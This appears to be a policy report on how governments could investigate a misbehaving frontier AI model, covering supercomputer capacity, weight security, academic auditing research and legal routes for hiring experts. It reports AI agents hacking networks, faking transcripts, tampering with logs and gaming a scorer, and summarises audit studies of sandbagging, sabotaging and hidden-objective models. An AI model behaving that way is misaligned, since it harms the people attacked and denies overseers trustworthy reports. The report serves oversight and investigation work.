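The model also needs working memory for a running record of everything it has read and written during a task. A smaller Mistral model, Medium 3.5, has 88 layers, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5*. With the dimensions given there and two bytes per value, each token adds about 360 kilobytes to the record. At that rate, a task of 100,000 tokens would need 36 GB, and one of a million tokens, the most Large 4 accepts, would need 360 GB. Large 4's actual figure could be several times higher or lower.

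Sixteen chips would leave 486 GB free, enough for about ten 100,000-token tasks at once or a single million-token one. Their total memory would be 46% more than the weights take up. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide for vLLM, a free program that runs AI models, recommends eight Nvidia H200 chips for Large 4's predecessor, which has 675 billion parameters. Those chips have about 1,130 GB between them, two-thirds more than that model's weights need. With the same margin, Large 4 would need about 20 chips, but 16 should be enough unless the tasks are very long.

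The next table repeats the calculation for other open-weight models, using the sizes in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. It assumes one byte per parameter, adds 40% for working memory, and rounds the number of chips up to a multiple of four, because Isambard-AI groups its chips in fours.

| Model | Parameters | Chips for the weights alone | Chips for a working copy | Copies on all of Isambard-AI |
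|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 4 | 8 | 681 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 8 | 12 | 454 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 11 | 16 | 340 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 17 | 24 | 227 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 30 | 44 | 123 |

A quarter of the machine would hold 85 copies of Large 4. If investigators needed 3,000 attempts at a two-hour task to catch a rare failure, they would finish in about eight hours with each copy handling ten attempts at a time, or in three days with each handling one. Either is fast enough, so memory is not the main obstacle for open-weight models.

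Investigators could use fewer chips by running a compressed copy of the model, but it might mislead them. Mistral publishes a version of Large 4 at half a byte per parameter, which takes up about 610 GB and would fit on eight Isambard-AI chips. It would run no faster, since vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* reports a speed gain only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, outsiders have compressed the weights much further, to under 300 GB, but nobody has published a measurement of how much this degrades the model. Compression changes the model slightly, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs could become more or less common. Investigators could explore with a compressed copy but should confirm their results on the full model.

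Hugging Face's staff got Large 4 running on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, too little for Mistral's official versions. The model generated about 15 tokens a second. A professor could use that setup to try a few prompts on the first morning, but generating a million tokens would take more than 18 hours.

### Recording what happens inside

Logs contain what a model wrote, which may not explain why it acted as it did. Researchers who study models' internals record activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next as the model processes each token. They can then change some of those values during a run and see whether the failure disappears.

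Each of the 88 layers in Medium 3.5 passes on 12,288 values per token. At two bytes per value, recording them all would produce about 2.2 megabytes per token, roughly half a million times the size of the text. A million-token run would produce 2.2 terabytes, and 3,000 such runs would produce 6.5 petabytes. That is more than a quarter of the storage on Isambard-AI, which has nearly 25 petabytes for all its users, according to the University of Bristol.

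Investigators don't need a full recording. Saving activations from every tenth layer for the 10,000 tokens before the failure takes about 2.2 GB per run, or 6.6 TB for all 3,000 runs. Investigators can also store the text of every run, which takes almost no space, and later feed any part of interest back through the model to get nearly the same activations. With a model like Large 4, they could also record which experts handled each token, using a few hundred bytes per token.

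The software is harder. Programs like vLLM discard activations as they run because their developers built them for speed. Researchers have tools for recording activations, but mostly use them on models small enough to fit on a few chips. A specialist would probably need several days to adapt one of these tools to a model spread over 16 chips in four groups. AISI or CAISI could do this in advance for the most popular open-weight models.

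### Retraining to test a cause

If investigators suspect that a model cheats because its developer rewarded it for passing tests by any means, they can check directly by training a copy without that reward and seeing whether it still cheats. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because for every parameter the chips also store a correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 16,800 GB for Large 4, or the memory of 175 chips. With working memory, the job might need 350 chips, about 6% of Isambard-AI. The chips have to exchange results at every step. Isambard-AI's internal network is fast enough for that, but the connections between chips rented from several companies would not be.

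A less compute-intensive method trains a small add-on while leaving the model's weights unchanged, and uses little more memory than running the model. It is useful after a theft, when the government wants to know how easily someone could train away the model's safeguards. It reveals much less about how a fault arose.

Time is a bigger problem than memory. Mistral trained Large 4 for another three weeks after releasing a preview on 6 October, and Lautier reports that its score on a test of completing tasks by typing computer commands rose from 28% to 41%. Repeating that one late stage of training on Isambard-AI could easily take as long. Investigators would also need the weights from before that stage, the practice tasks and the scoring rules. Public machines could repeat the training, but investigators would have to get these materials from the developer, because an open-weight release normally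 includes only the finished weights.

### Searching the logs

The model used to analyze the logs should not itself be under suspicion, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in the Hugging Face investigation. A public supercomputer could run a different model and keep the logs off any AI company's servers.

The volume is manageable. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, twelve sweeps would mean reading 31 billion tokens. The 85 copies of Large 4 on a quarter of Isambard-AI would finish in about 20 hours if each read 5,000 tokens a second. Both the transcript length and the reading speed are guesses. If the transcripts were three times as long and each copy read a third as fast, the search would take about eight days. At $0.70 per million tokens, Mistral would charge about $22,000 for the same reading through its online service, which investigators could use only for logs they were free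 to send there.

Large 4 might refuse to do the work. Mistral claims that the model rejects 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks and that its safeguards distinguish defence from attack, News.at reported. Hugging Face found that other companies' safeguards could not make this distinction. The licence allows users to retrain the model, so investigators could remove the refusals, but that would take time during a crisis. They should test the model on old attack logs beforehand. Anyone who offers Large 4 to others as a service needs a separate licence, so a university should also check whether it needs one to host the model for outside investigators.

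### Software written for other machines

Programmers usually write AI software for Nvidia's chips first, but the largest machines at the Department of Energy's laboratories use AMD chips (Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore) or Intel chips (Aurora at Argonne). Well-known open-weight models often run on AMD chips soon after release, but a tool that one researcher wrote for recording activations may have run only on Nvidia's. Isambard-AI, which has Nvidia chips, therefore suits this work better than some much larger machines. Britain's other public machine, Zenith, may not suit it as well.

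Even Isambard-AI pairs its Nvidia graphics chips with Arm processors, while most server software is compiled for Intel's design. This is a problem for investigators who want to rerun an agent, because they need the software environment it worked in as well as the model. OpenAI's agents exploited a particular JFrog product, so a faithful rerun would need the same version of that product on a similar network. Investigators could recreate this environment on ordinary servers and connect it to the model on the supercomputer, but they would then have to secure the connection against an agent skilled at hacking.

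Chips also differ slightly in how they round numbers. Over thousands of tokens, these differences can change what an agent does, so investigators cannot expect to replay a failure exactly and can only measure how often it happens.

### Queues built for long jobs

On most scientific supercomputers, a user submits a program, waits in a queue, and gets a block of chips for a fixed time. That works well for a climate simulation, but investigators have to try something, look at the result, and change it, and an agent needs a model that stays running throughout its task. A six-hour wait between attempts would allow only four attempts a day.

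Operators can get around this by reserving a block of chips. They can also store the models in advance, since downloading Large 4 over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and somebody then has to get it running. The five models in the table above would take up about 6.5 terabytes, less than 0.03% of Isambard-AI's storage. If AISI kept them there with instructions it had already tested, it could start work within minutes of getting the chips.

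### How OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos

Scientific supercomputers can't support a forensic analysis of a closed model unless its developer hands over the weights. OpenAI has publicly done so once, for the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on Venado, which would move to a classified network and serve the three weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* added that Microsoft would help and that the model would be o1 or another in the same series.

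In May, OpenAI's staff arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards, carrying the weights of a newer model, o3, in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on the classified network by 28 August. The weights arrived three to four months after the January announcement, and classified use began within seven. The two sides must also have negotiated for some time before the announcement.

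Venado has 2,560 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, enough for 160 copies of a model the size of Large 4. It has no connection to the internet, which protects the weights as well as the laboratory's nuclear data. Scientists at the three laboratories use o3 from their desks much as the public uses ChatGPT, so a supercomputer can run a model on demand. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's supercomputing, told Vox that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on it. Venado's move to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects. In a crisis, investigators would have to take chips from weapons scientists who rely on them.

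Delivering the briefcases probably took less time than the agreement, the installation and the security approvals. Most of the work on those three would not need repeating for another OpenAI model. Los Alamos now has the machine, staff with clearances and a working relationship with the company, so it might install a second OpenAI model within weeks. Installing a model from a developer that had never done this would take longer.

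Venado is a weaker precedent for an investigation than for ordinary use. OpenAI provided o3 for scientists to query, in a partnership that both sides were glad to publicise. The public accounts do not mention anyone examining o3's activations or retraining it. A company whose model had just attacked somebody would have less reason to share it. Investigators would also need the company's engineers, because a closed model's weights are of little use without the company's own software.

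Putting a model that breaks into networks on a network that holds nuclear weapons data would also be dangerous. Venado's lack of an internet connection would have kept AISI's agents away from real people in July, but Los Alamos would be right to refuse to host such a model. The separate isolated computer that Generous and colleagues proposed would be safer, and Venado shows that the government could get closed weights onto one.

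### Protecting weights on a shared machine

A public research machine can have thousands of users, and a spy needs only one of their accounts to get started. CSIS describes unreleased weights as high-value targets and cites Silk Typhoon, a China-linked group that has used stolen digital keys and hijacked cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. It warns that even the laboratories' isolated networks are vulnerable, and that the unclassified systems around them are more exposed. It also warns that if a thief went after a company's model at a weapons laboratory, the US government might mistake the theft for spying on its nuclear weapons and respond much more harshly.

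Operators can reduce the risk of theft by giving investigators a block of chips that nobody else uses, encrypting the weights in storage and admitting only a few named administrators. They can also limit how fast data leaves the block, since findings are mostly text and need little bandwidth. At ten megabits a second, a thief would need nearly ten days to copy 1,050 GB of weights, compared with just over two hours at a gigabit. The slower rate gives operators time to notice, although compressed weights would take less time to copy.

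The company would also want proof that every copy had been deleted afterwards. This is hard to prove, as OpenAI overlooked a running copy of its own model in July. These precautions are unnecessary for open-weight models, which is another reason to use the public machines for those first.

### Working inside the developer's own systems

Investigators could avoid moving the weights by working at the company. Its computers already run the model with the right software, and its staff have the logs, the earlier versions of the weights and the training data needed for retraining. OpenAI's outside team started work on the evening it signed its agreement. Work on a closed model could not start that quickly on any public supercomputer, so working at the company is the better choice for the first few days of a crisis.

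The main drawback of running the analysis on the company's own machines is that the company controls them. It can watch what investigators run, decide what else they may see, and ask them to leave. Records kept on those machines may also be unreliable as evidence if the model under investigation has broken into the network. OpenAI's agents, for example, took over one of the company's internal services and faked parts of some transcripts.

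The company could set aside an isolated group of computers in its own data centre, where government staff control the accounts and record every test. That would protect the weights at least as well as a university could, and it would stop the company from secretly following the investigation. Investigators could then take away a sample of the logs and search it again with a different model on a public machine to check their on-site results. The government would need to move the weights only if the company obstructed the work or could no longer trust its own systems, and it should expect the move to take weeks.

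Even this arrangement fails if nobody can still run the model, as happened with the main model behind the July attack. A company can take a dangerous model out of service and still keep one isolated copy for investigators. CAISI and AISI could ask for this in their testing agreements now, before a specific failure makes a company's lawyers cautious.

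## Whether academic researchers can investigate a failing frontier model

University researchers probably could not investigate a failed frontier model alone in the first days of a crisis. They know a lot about probing models, but few have investigated a real failure. In the best published tests of such investigations, most of the investigators were AI agents or specialists at AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. With practice beforehand and help from the developer's staff, academics could do several important parts of an investigation.

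### Who has the skills

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for Law & AI, lists eight categories of AI security expert in its main text and adds a ninth, security engineering, in Appendix A. It also describes seven hypothetical crises, such as a hostile state hiding a backdoor in the software that defends power grids, and lists the categories each would need. The table counts how many of the seven crises would need each category. The ratings are rough judgements based on the institute's account of each sector and on what the organisations have published.

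| Category | Crises that need it | Universities | National laboratories | Nonprofits | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | 7 | Some | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | 6 | Strong | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | 4 | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | 4 | Little | Some | Little | Strong |
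| Adversarial defence | 4 | Strong | Some | Some | Strong |
| Data integrity and forensics | 4 | Some | Some | Little | Strong |
| Systems safety and risk governance | 1 | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Security engineering | 0 | Little | Strong | Little | Strong |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | 0 | Some | Little | Little | Strong |

Foundational research includes interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Adversarial defence includes finding and removing backdoors. Model evaluation, the category most in demand, includes forensic work such as tracing a harmful answer to the weights, the instructions or a later round of training. The two zeros probably understate the need, since the institute expects its experts to tighten security after weights are stolen but does not list security engineers for that crisis.

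Universities are strong in foundational research, which six of the seven crises require, but the institute warns that theoretical knowledge can be hard to apply in real time and that academics are less used to urgent work. It also found that specialists from different fields typically need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language. An interpretability student and a weapons chemist who first met on the day of an attack would lack one.

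Published AI safety research is also narrow preparation for an investigation. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which criticises the field for neglecting evidence of harm to Black communities, classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. More than a third were about interpretability and nearly a fifth about red-teaming. Only 0.8% (about 17 papers) used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% (about 9) audited a system. Some of those probably came from companies, so academics may have written fewer. Almost 94% of the papers relied on automated measurements. Benchmark research starts with a question chosen in advance, whereas an investigator has to work backwards from one strange event.

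### Audits of planted flaws

Nobody knows the right answer when a real model fails, so researchers test their methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known of these audits, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring, and then to hide that aim. Four teams investigated without knowing what the flaw was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result is encouraging because OpenAI's agents were also trying to fool a scorer in July 2026.

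AISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI then set a harder test with help from Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over five models, two of which hid some of their abilities unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but the team that prepared them gave two of them odd habits to mislead the auditors. One of these sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

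Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were hiding something. They had the weights and could study the models' internals but not retrain them, and they classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, including a small one that the opposing team had padded to look larger. The only model they were confident was fit for release was one of the two hiding something. After another 80 hours, with permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

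The auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, which failed because both deceptive models had learned to copy a weaker model's mistakes. A probe, a simple program that reads activations for signs of deception, correctly flagged one of the two, but it also raised false alarms and the auditors didn't trust it enough. Retraining worked better. A single correct example was enough to restore a deceptive model's full ability, although it sometimes improved harmless models too. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on the padded model, or on the hacking test that would probably have exposed the second deceptive model.

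The auditors spent 240 person-hours, or 30 eight-hour days, compared with the 18 person-days that the outside researchers spent at OpenAI. They also had time to prepare their methods beforehand. Their result suggests that a few visiting professors may be unable to clear a model for a government in a week. But the auditors' opponents were trying to fool them and had trained the flaws in directly, which Taylor and colleagues think may make the flaws harder to find than accidental ones.

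Auditors do much better when the model doesn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested Anthropic's own procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. An AI agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does this job before Anthropic's real releases, then had two hours and classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed the other two models' sabotage in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

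### Audits by AI agents

Human audits are hard to repeat, because each auditor can take the test only once and experts are few. In 2025 Anthropic therefore gave the hidden-objective model to AI agents, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often fixated on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the guess and confirmed it. Interpretability tools and a way to search the training data were key to the agents' success, but Anthropic had developed the agents on the same test, which may have inflated the results.

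*AuditBench* gives a less favourable picture of access to weights. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model.

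The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the test model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised success from about 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but slightly reduced it on models with stronger training in concealment. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

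One version of the model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that examined its internals revealed this. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent worked out the behavior from that.

Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench* and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. The paper reports that its own method, which retrains the model in a limited way, worked on all seven. Sheshadri and colleagues based their main results on the larger models, so the screening does not overturn those results.

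In a crisis, investigators should ask for permission to retrain a copy of the failing model as well as to examine its internals. The AISI contest results also support this, though five models and one team of auditors are too few to measure the benefit.

The agents have also changed what human experts need to do. Software can now hold thousands of conversations overnight, but it still misses what the evidence means. One *AuditBench* model had a planted habit of cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. An interpretability tool showed the agent that the model's internal activity was related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. A good doctoral student might have made the connection, which suggests that academics would be most useful for proposing explanations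 and judging evidence. Reading transcripts took up much of the investigators' time in July, but it is becoming less of a reason to recruit academics.

### Where academics would fall short

Most of these test models are small. Llama 3.3 has about a fifteenth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, so researchers used to working with Llama would first have to adapt their tools. The planted flaws are also artificial. Brief training on a narrow behaviour leaves clear traces inside a model, whereas a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse. Outsiders may not have access to a model like the one that fails. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the July attack, so no university could have studied it in advance.

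The audits also examined one model at a time, usually in conversation, whereas in July hundreds of agents were working together. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had a trick that could beat the whole test, and that some later tried to tamper with the logs. An investigator has to work out which agent had the idea, which ones copied it and which ones knew it was wrong. Social scientists who study online groups might help with this, but probably nobody at a university has done it for a swarm of capable AI agents under a deadline.

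Academics have also had little chance to learn how developers train their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, a model's written reasoning, access to its internals or even basic documentation. But evidence suggests that training records matter a great deal. Searching the training data was one of the keys to finding the hidden objective in Anthropic's test. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to search for similar incidents during training, and ideally to remove part of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. An academic who has never seen a developer's records would need someone to explain them before starting either task.

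Knowing how the company uses its models also matters. The sabotaging models in Bowman's test misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's own work and some other coding tasks. On unrelated prompts they looked much like the harmless models, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that they would be hard to identify without data from the right settings. A professor with the weights but no examples of the company's internal work might well have declared the sabotaging models safe.

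Working to a deadline is a separate skill. The auditors in the AISI contest were specialists and still ran out of time before using their best method on every model. Bowman succeeded in two hours partly because he knew which conversations to read first. Academics usually decide for themselves when a result is ready, and a reviewer who wants another experiment can delay a paper by months. In a crisis, academics would have to report on the third day what they believed, how sure they were, and what they had not checked.

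### What academics would add

The strongest reason to include academic researchers is their independence. Anthropic ran three of the five audits above and its staff helped with the other two, so one company has shaped most of the evidence on how well audits work. It has been candid about the failures, including those of its own agents. But a government that wants to know whether a company's checks would catch a dangerous model should ask someone outside that company to design the test. University researchers can do this, and two of the people behind *AuditBench* are at the University of Freiburg.

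Academics are also strong in interpretability, although the audits show that it helps only in some cases. One *AuditBench* model opposed AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in eight by using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations into features that people can label. Three other tools did better still, and two of them didn't use the model's internals. An institute should therefore recruit people who are good at prompting and retraining to work alongside its interpretability specialists.

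Outsiders can also check a developer's explanation. If OpenAI says that a badly designed test caused its agents to cheat, an academic group can build a similar test for an open-weight model and see whether that model cheats too. The result would not prove what happened at OpenAI, but it would show whether the explanation is plausible, and the group would need nothing secret.

### What they can learn beforehand

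Some of the missing knowledge is general and some exists only inside the company.

| What investigators need to know | Can outsiders learn it before a crisis? | How |
|---|---|---|
| How to run, probe and retrain a very large model | Yes | Practice on open-weight models |
| How to tell a dangerous flaw from a harmless quirk | Yes | Audits that include harmless models |
| How to search transcripts with an AI model and catch its errors | Yes | Practice on published transcripts |
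| How a developer's models normally behave | Partly | Tests of released models, and placements |
| What the developer trained and rewarded the model for | No | The company's records and staff |
| How the company set up the failed test, and where the logs are | No | The company's records and staff |

Exercises could teach the first three, and much of the material is free. Anthropic has released a copy of its hidden-objective model, and the AISI contest's models and the *AuditBench* set are public. The answers are public too, so an exercise would need new flaws, which organisers could plant using the process Sheshadri and colleagues published for making their models.

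A useful exercise would give a team several unfamiliar models on Monday and require a written judgement on each by Wednesday evening. Some of the models should be harmless, because auditors in the AISI contest raised many false alarms.

The computing would be cheap. A 70-billion-parameter model fits easily on four of Isambard-AI's chips, and running them for three days would use 288 GPU hours, or about $1,150 at the illustrative $4 an hour. A model as large as Mistral Large 4 would take 16 chips and cost about $4,600, so moving from small models to large ones is affordable. Ten experts' time would cost much more than the computing, and so would the weeks someone spent planting the flaws.

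Placements would teach academics things that exercises can't. Anthropic runs a fellowship in AI safety research, and fellows produced much of *AuditBench*. Fellows learn which tools the company uses and whom to ask, but they leave with a tie to the company. An institute could reduce this problem by sending former Anthropic fellows to investigate other developers, although they wouldn't know those developers' tools. A few weeks at AISI or METR would give academics practice on unreleased models without tying them to one developer, if the developers agreed to give them access.

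Exercises and placements cannot teach an academic what a developer did to a particular model last month. The outside researchers at OpenAI learned some of this by questioning nine of its staff, and an institute could arrange the same help in advance. Its testing agreements could require each developer to name two or three engineers who would answer investigators' questions within a day, and to keep a short guide to where it stores its training records and logs. Each visiting academic could then decide what to look for and work beside one of those engineers, who would know where to find it.

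## Legal routes for tasking laboratories and universities quickly

Before an expert can examine a failing model for the government, an agency has to settle who pays them, who is responsible for their mistakes, and what they may disclose afterwards. It can do this through an order to a laboratory, a contract, a grant or a temporary job. The quickest route depends mainly on who employs the expert.

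### How the Energy Department directs its own laboratories

Contractors run the Energy Department's laboratories under long-term operating contracts. If the department's own budget covers a piece of work, officials can direct a contractor to do it without negotiating anything new. That is probably how the first laboratory staff reached Houston about 11 days after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout.

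CAISI could ask the U.S. Department of Energy to task its laboratories on CAISI's behalf. The department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST covers joint work on AI, including frontier models. Laboratory staff take part at the direction of the department or the NNSA, and each side pays its own costs. The department also promises its "best effort" to meet requests for supercomputer time. On paper, CAISI could therefore get half a dozen scientists quickly and without paying for them.

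The memorandum is not legally binding, and it commits neither side to provide money or staff. It runs until August 2029 unless one side withdraws with 30 days' notice. President Trump has since revoked the executive order on which part of it was based.

The division of labour between the Energy and Commerce Departments is also awkward for CAISI. Energy leads tests for nuclear and radiological dangers, and runs classified tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce leads the unclassified tests for cyberattack, autonomy and loss of control, and negotiates on behalf of both departments for access to AI companies' models. An incident like the July intrusion would therefore fall mainly to CAISI, which has far fewer people than the Energy Department.

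Congress also approves money for particular purposes. The NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science programme could reasonably pay its own experts to judge whether a model had helped somebody design a bomb. The programme would find it much harder to justify investigating AI agents that broke into a software company, so CAISI would probably have to pay for that.

### A request from CAISI to Livermore

Suppose an AI agent has attacked several companies and CAISI wants six Livermore scientists for a month. NIST could buy their time under the Economy Act of 1932, which allows one federal agency to order services from another if the head of the ordering agency decides that this is in the government's interest. The Energy Department calls work for outside customers a Strategic Partnership Project. It rewrote the rules in August 2026, and under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership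 Projects* (2026) the request would go roughly like this:

1. CAISI and Livermore agree on the work and its full cost.
2. NIST confirms in writing that the order complies with the Economy Act and the competition rules and that, to the best of its knowledge, Livermore will not be competing directly with private companies. The department supplies a sample statement, which is two sentences long.
3. A federal contracting officer certifies that the work fits the missions of the department and the laboratory, will not harm the department's own programmes, will not compete directly with private companies and will not create a burden later. Livermore's contractor cannot do this itself.
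4. The two agencies sign an agreement, and the contracting officer adds the work and the money to Livermore's operating contract.
5. Livermore releases the scientists, who charge their hours to the new project.

The order sets no deadline for any of these steps. The forms are short, but several offices have to act, and the third step requires judgement. Companies sell red-teaming, so a careful official might doubt that Livermore could do it without competing with them. The DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science* traces the restriction on such competition to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opens the laboratories to outsiders only when private facilities are unavailable and the work does not hinder the department's mission. CAISI would have a stronger case if it asked for something companies can't easily offer, such as weapons scientists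 working on classified computers. It should also approach Livermore directly, because a laboratory can't bid against other suppliers.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. The department's *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects* require the customer to pay the full cost of the work, including overheads. At an illustrative full cost of $500,000 a year per scientist, six scientists would cost $250,000 for a month, or 2.5% of CAISI's $10 million budget.

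CAISI could remove most of the delay by arranging two documents in advance. The first is an umbrella agreement, which sets general terms for all of a customer's projects and which the department encourages its contracting officers to use. The second is a "master scope of work", which describes a whole category of projects and which an officer can approve. If Livermore then confirmed in writing that a new request fitted the description, the officer would not have to approve it separately, but would still have to add the money to the contract. A master scope can cover classified work only if a federal security official approves. The scientists could plausibly start within two or three days with both documents in place, compared with perhaps several weeks without them.

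In a national emergency, the department can exempt a project from these rules altogether, but the request has to go to headquarters, so this saves time only if someone there answers quickly. The order also excludes emergencies involving the protection of life, law enforcement or disaster assistance. Lawyers might decide that this exclusion covers an FBI request about an AI agent's hacking, although the clause doesn't mention computers. Work that the Department of Homeland Security funds directly falls under a separate order. In some crises, CAISI might therefore do better to let the FBI or CISA place the request, provided lawyers have checked beforehand that this is quicker.

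### When the customer is a company or a foreign government

An AI developer could also hire a laboratory, perhaps to check whether its model had revealed weapons secrets. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) allows contracting officers to let a laboratory approve low-risk projects itself, within a scope the department has already approved. Customers can pay with federal money if the terms of their funding allow it, so a nonprofit such as METR might use a federal grant to hire laboratory staff.

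AISI could also be a customer, since the department can accept foreign governments as outside sponsors. But its programme officials have to review foreign-sponsored agreements that use technology their programmes developed. For a joint investigation, it would probably be easier for CAISI to hire the laboratory and share the results with AISI.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) suits a project in which both sides contribute. GAO's *Technology Transfer* explains that the partner can pay for the laboratory's research but the laboratory can't pay the partner, so Livermore could not use a CRADA to hire a professor. The two sides also negotiate rights to any inventions in advance, which is sensible for research but inconvenient in an emergency, when nobody expects a patent.

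GAO (1994) found that the Energy Department's process for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) generally took three to five times longer than those of NIST and the Army, partly because the law required it to review two separate documents for each agreement at a contractor-run laboratory. The department was already trying to speed up the process then, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long it takes in 2026. CAISI can in any case sign its own CRADAs, and NIST has announced one with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

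### Contracts with universities, nonprofits and companies

Federal agencies normally have to advertise a contract and compare bids, which can take up to two years. If the need is unusually urgent, they can skip the public notice and open competition, and a rival's formal protest does not stop the work. An agency can't use this exception to make up for its own failure to plan, and a company that lost out might argue that CAISI had years of warning about AI agents escaping their tests.

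An agency can instead set up a standing contract. It chooses several suppliers and agrees terms with them in advance, then issues a task order whenever it needs something. Contracting experts interviewed for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* estimated that a task order takes weeks, or at most one to two months. Setting up the standing contract takes several months or more.

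Even a few weeks to issue a task order would be slow, given that OpenAI's outside investigators published their full report four weeks after they signed their agreement. An agency could avoid much of that delay by drafting the first task order along with the contract, with the price and starting time filled in and only the details of the incident left to add. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already signs advance contracts for disaster supplies and services.

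CAISI might also be able to redirect existing government contracts. One expert told the same researchers that many contracts, especially with intelligence agencies, let the customer change the work's focus if its mission requires it. CAISI would then get people who already have clearances and government accounts. Alliant 2, a government-wide contract for information technology, also covers AI, but its suppliers mostly modernise agencies' systems, and few of them are likely to have investigated a frontier model.

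Contractors can investigate and advise, but federal officials have to make the decisions. If a contractor concludes that a model is too dangerous to switch back on, an official must decide what to do, and the agency needs enough experts of its own to challenge the advice. CAISI could probably supervise one or two teams of contractors but would struggle with ten.

The departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security can also use "other transactions", agreements exempt from most procurement rules. Congress has not given the Commerce Department this power. The government used other transactions heavily during the pandemic to develop vaccines and treatments, but they are a poor way to hire people quickly. They are meant for research and prototypes, and they can take longer to award than ordinary contracts because the two sides negotiate almost every term.

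Other transaction agreements would be more useful before a crisis. The Energy Department could use one to develop the isolated computer that Los Alamos researchers have proposed for studying dangerous models. The EFI Foundation's *The Untapped Benefits of DOE's Other Transaction Authority* (2026) treats the department's power to make these agreements as underused. In July the department drafted a sample, *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026), which lets applicants' lawyers read the terms before anyone wins an award. The department could just as easily publish a sample agreement for emergency AI work.

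NSF can fund university researchers quickly through its RAPID grants, which exist for events such as earthquakes, where evidence disappears if researchers wait for the normal process. A researcher talks to an NSF programme officer before sending a short proposal, which NSF's own staff can approve without outside reviewers. The grants have usually been limited to $200,000 and one year. NSF can often award them within weeks, and it made many during the pandemic.

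An NSF RAPID grant would suit a university team that wanted to reproduce a failure in an open-weight model. It would be a poor choice for a confidential investigation, because a grant supports the researcher's own project, NSF can't direct the work from day to day, and the researcher would expect to publish the results.

### Hiring individuals

The government can also make an outside expert a temporary member of its staff. The table shows the four routes that would matter most in an AI crisis.

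| Route | Who is eligible | Main limit | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs | Two years, renewable once | Three to six months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Cannot do the work of regular employees | No reliable average, but internal reviews slow it |
| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | 30 days, renewable once | Perhaps days or a couple of weeks in a crisis |
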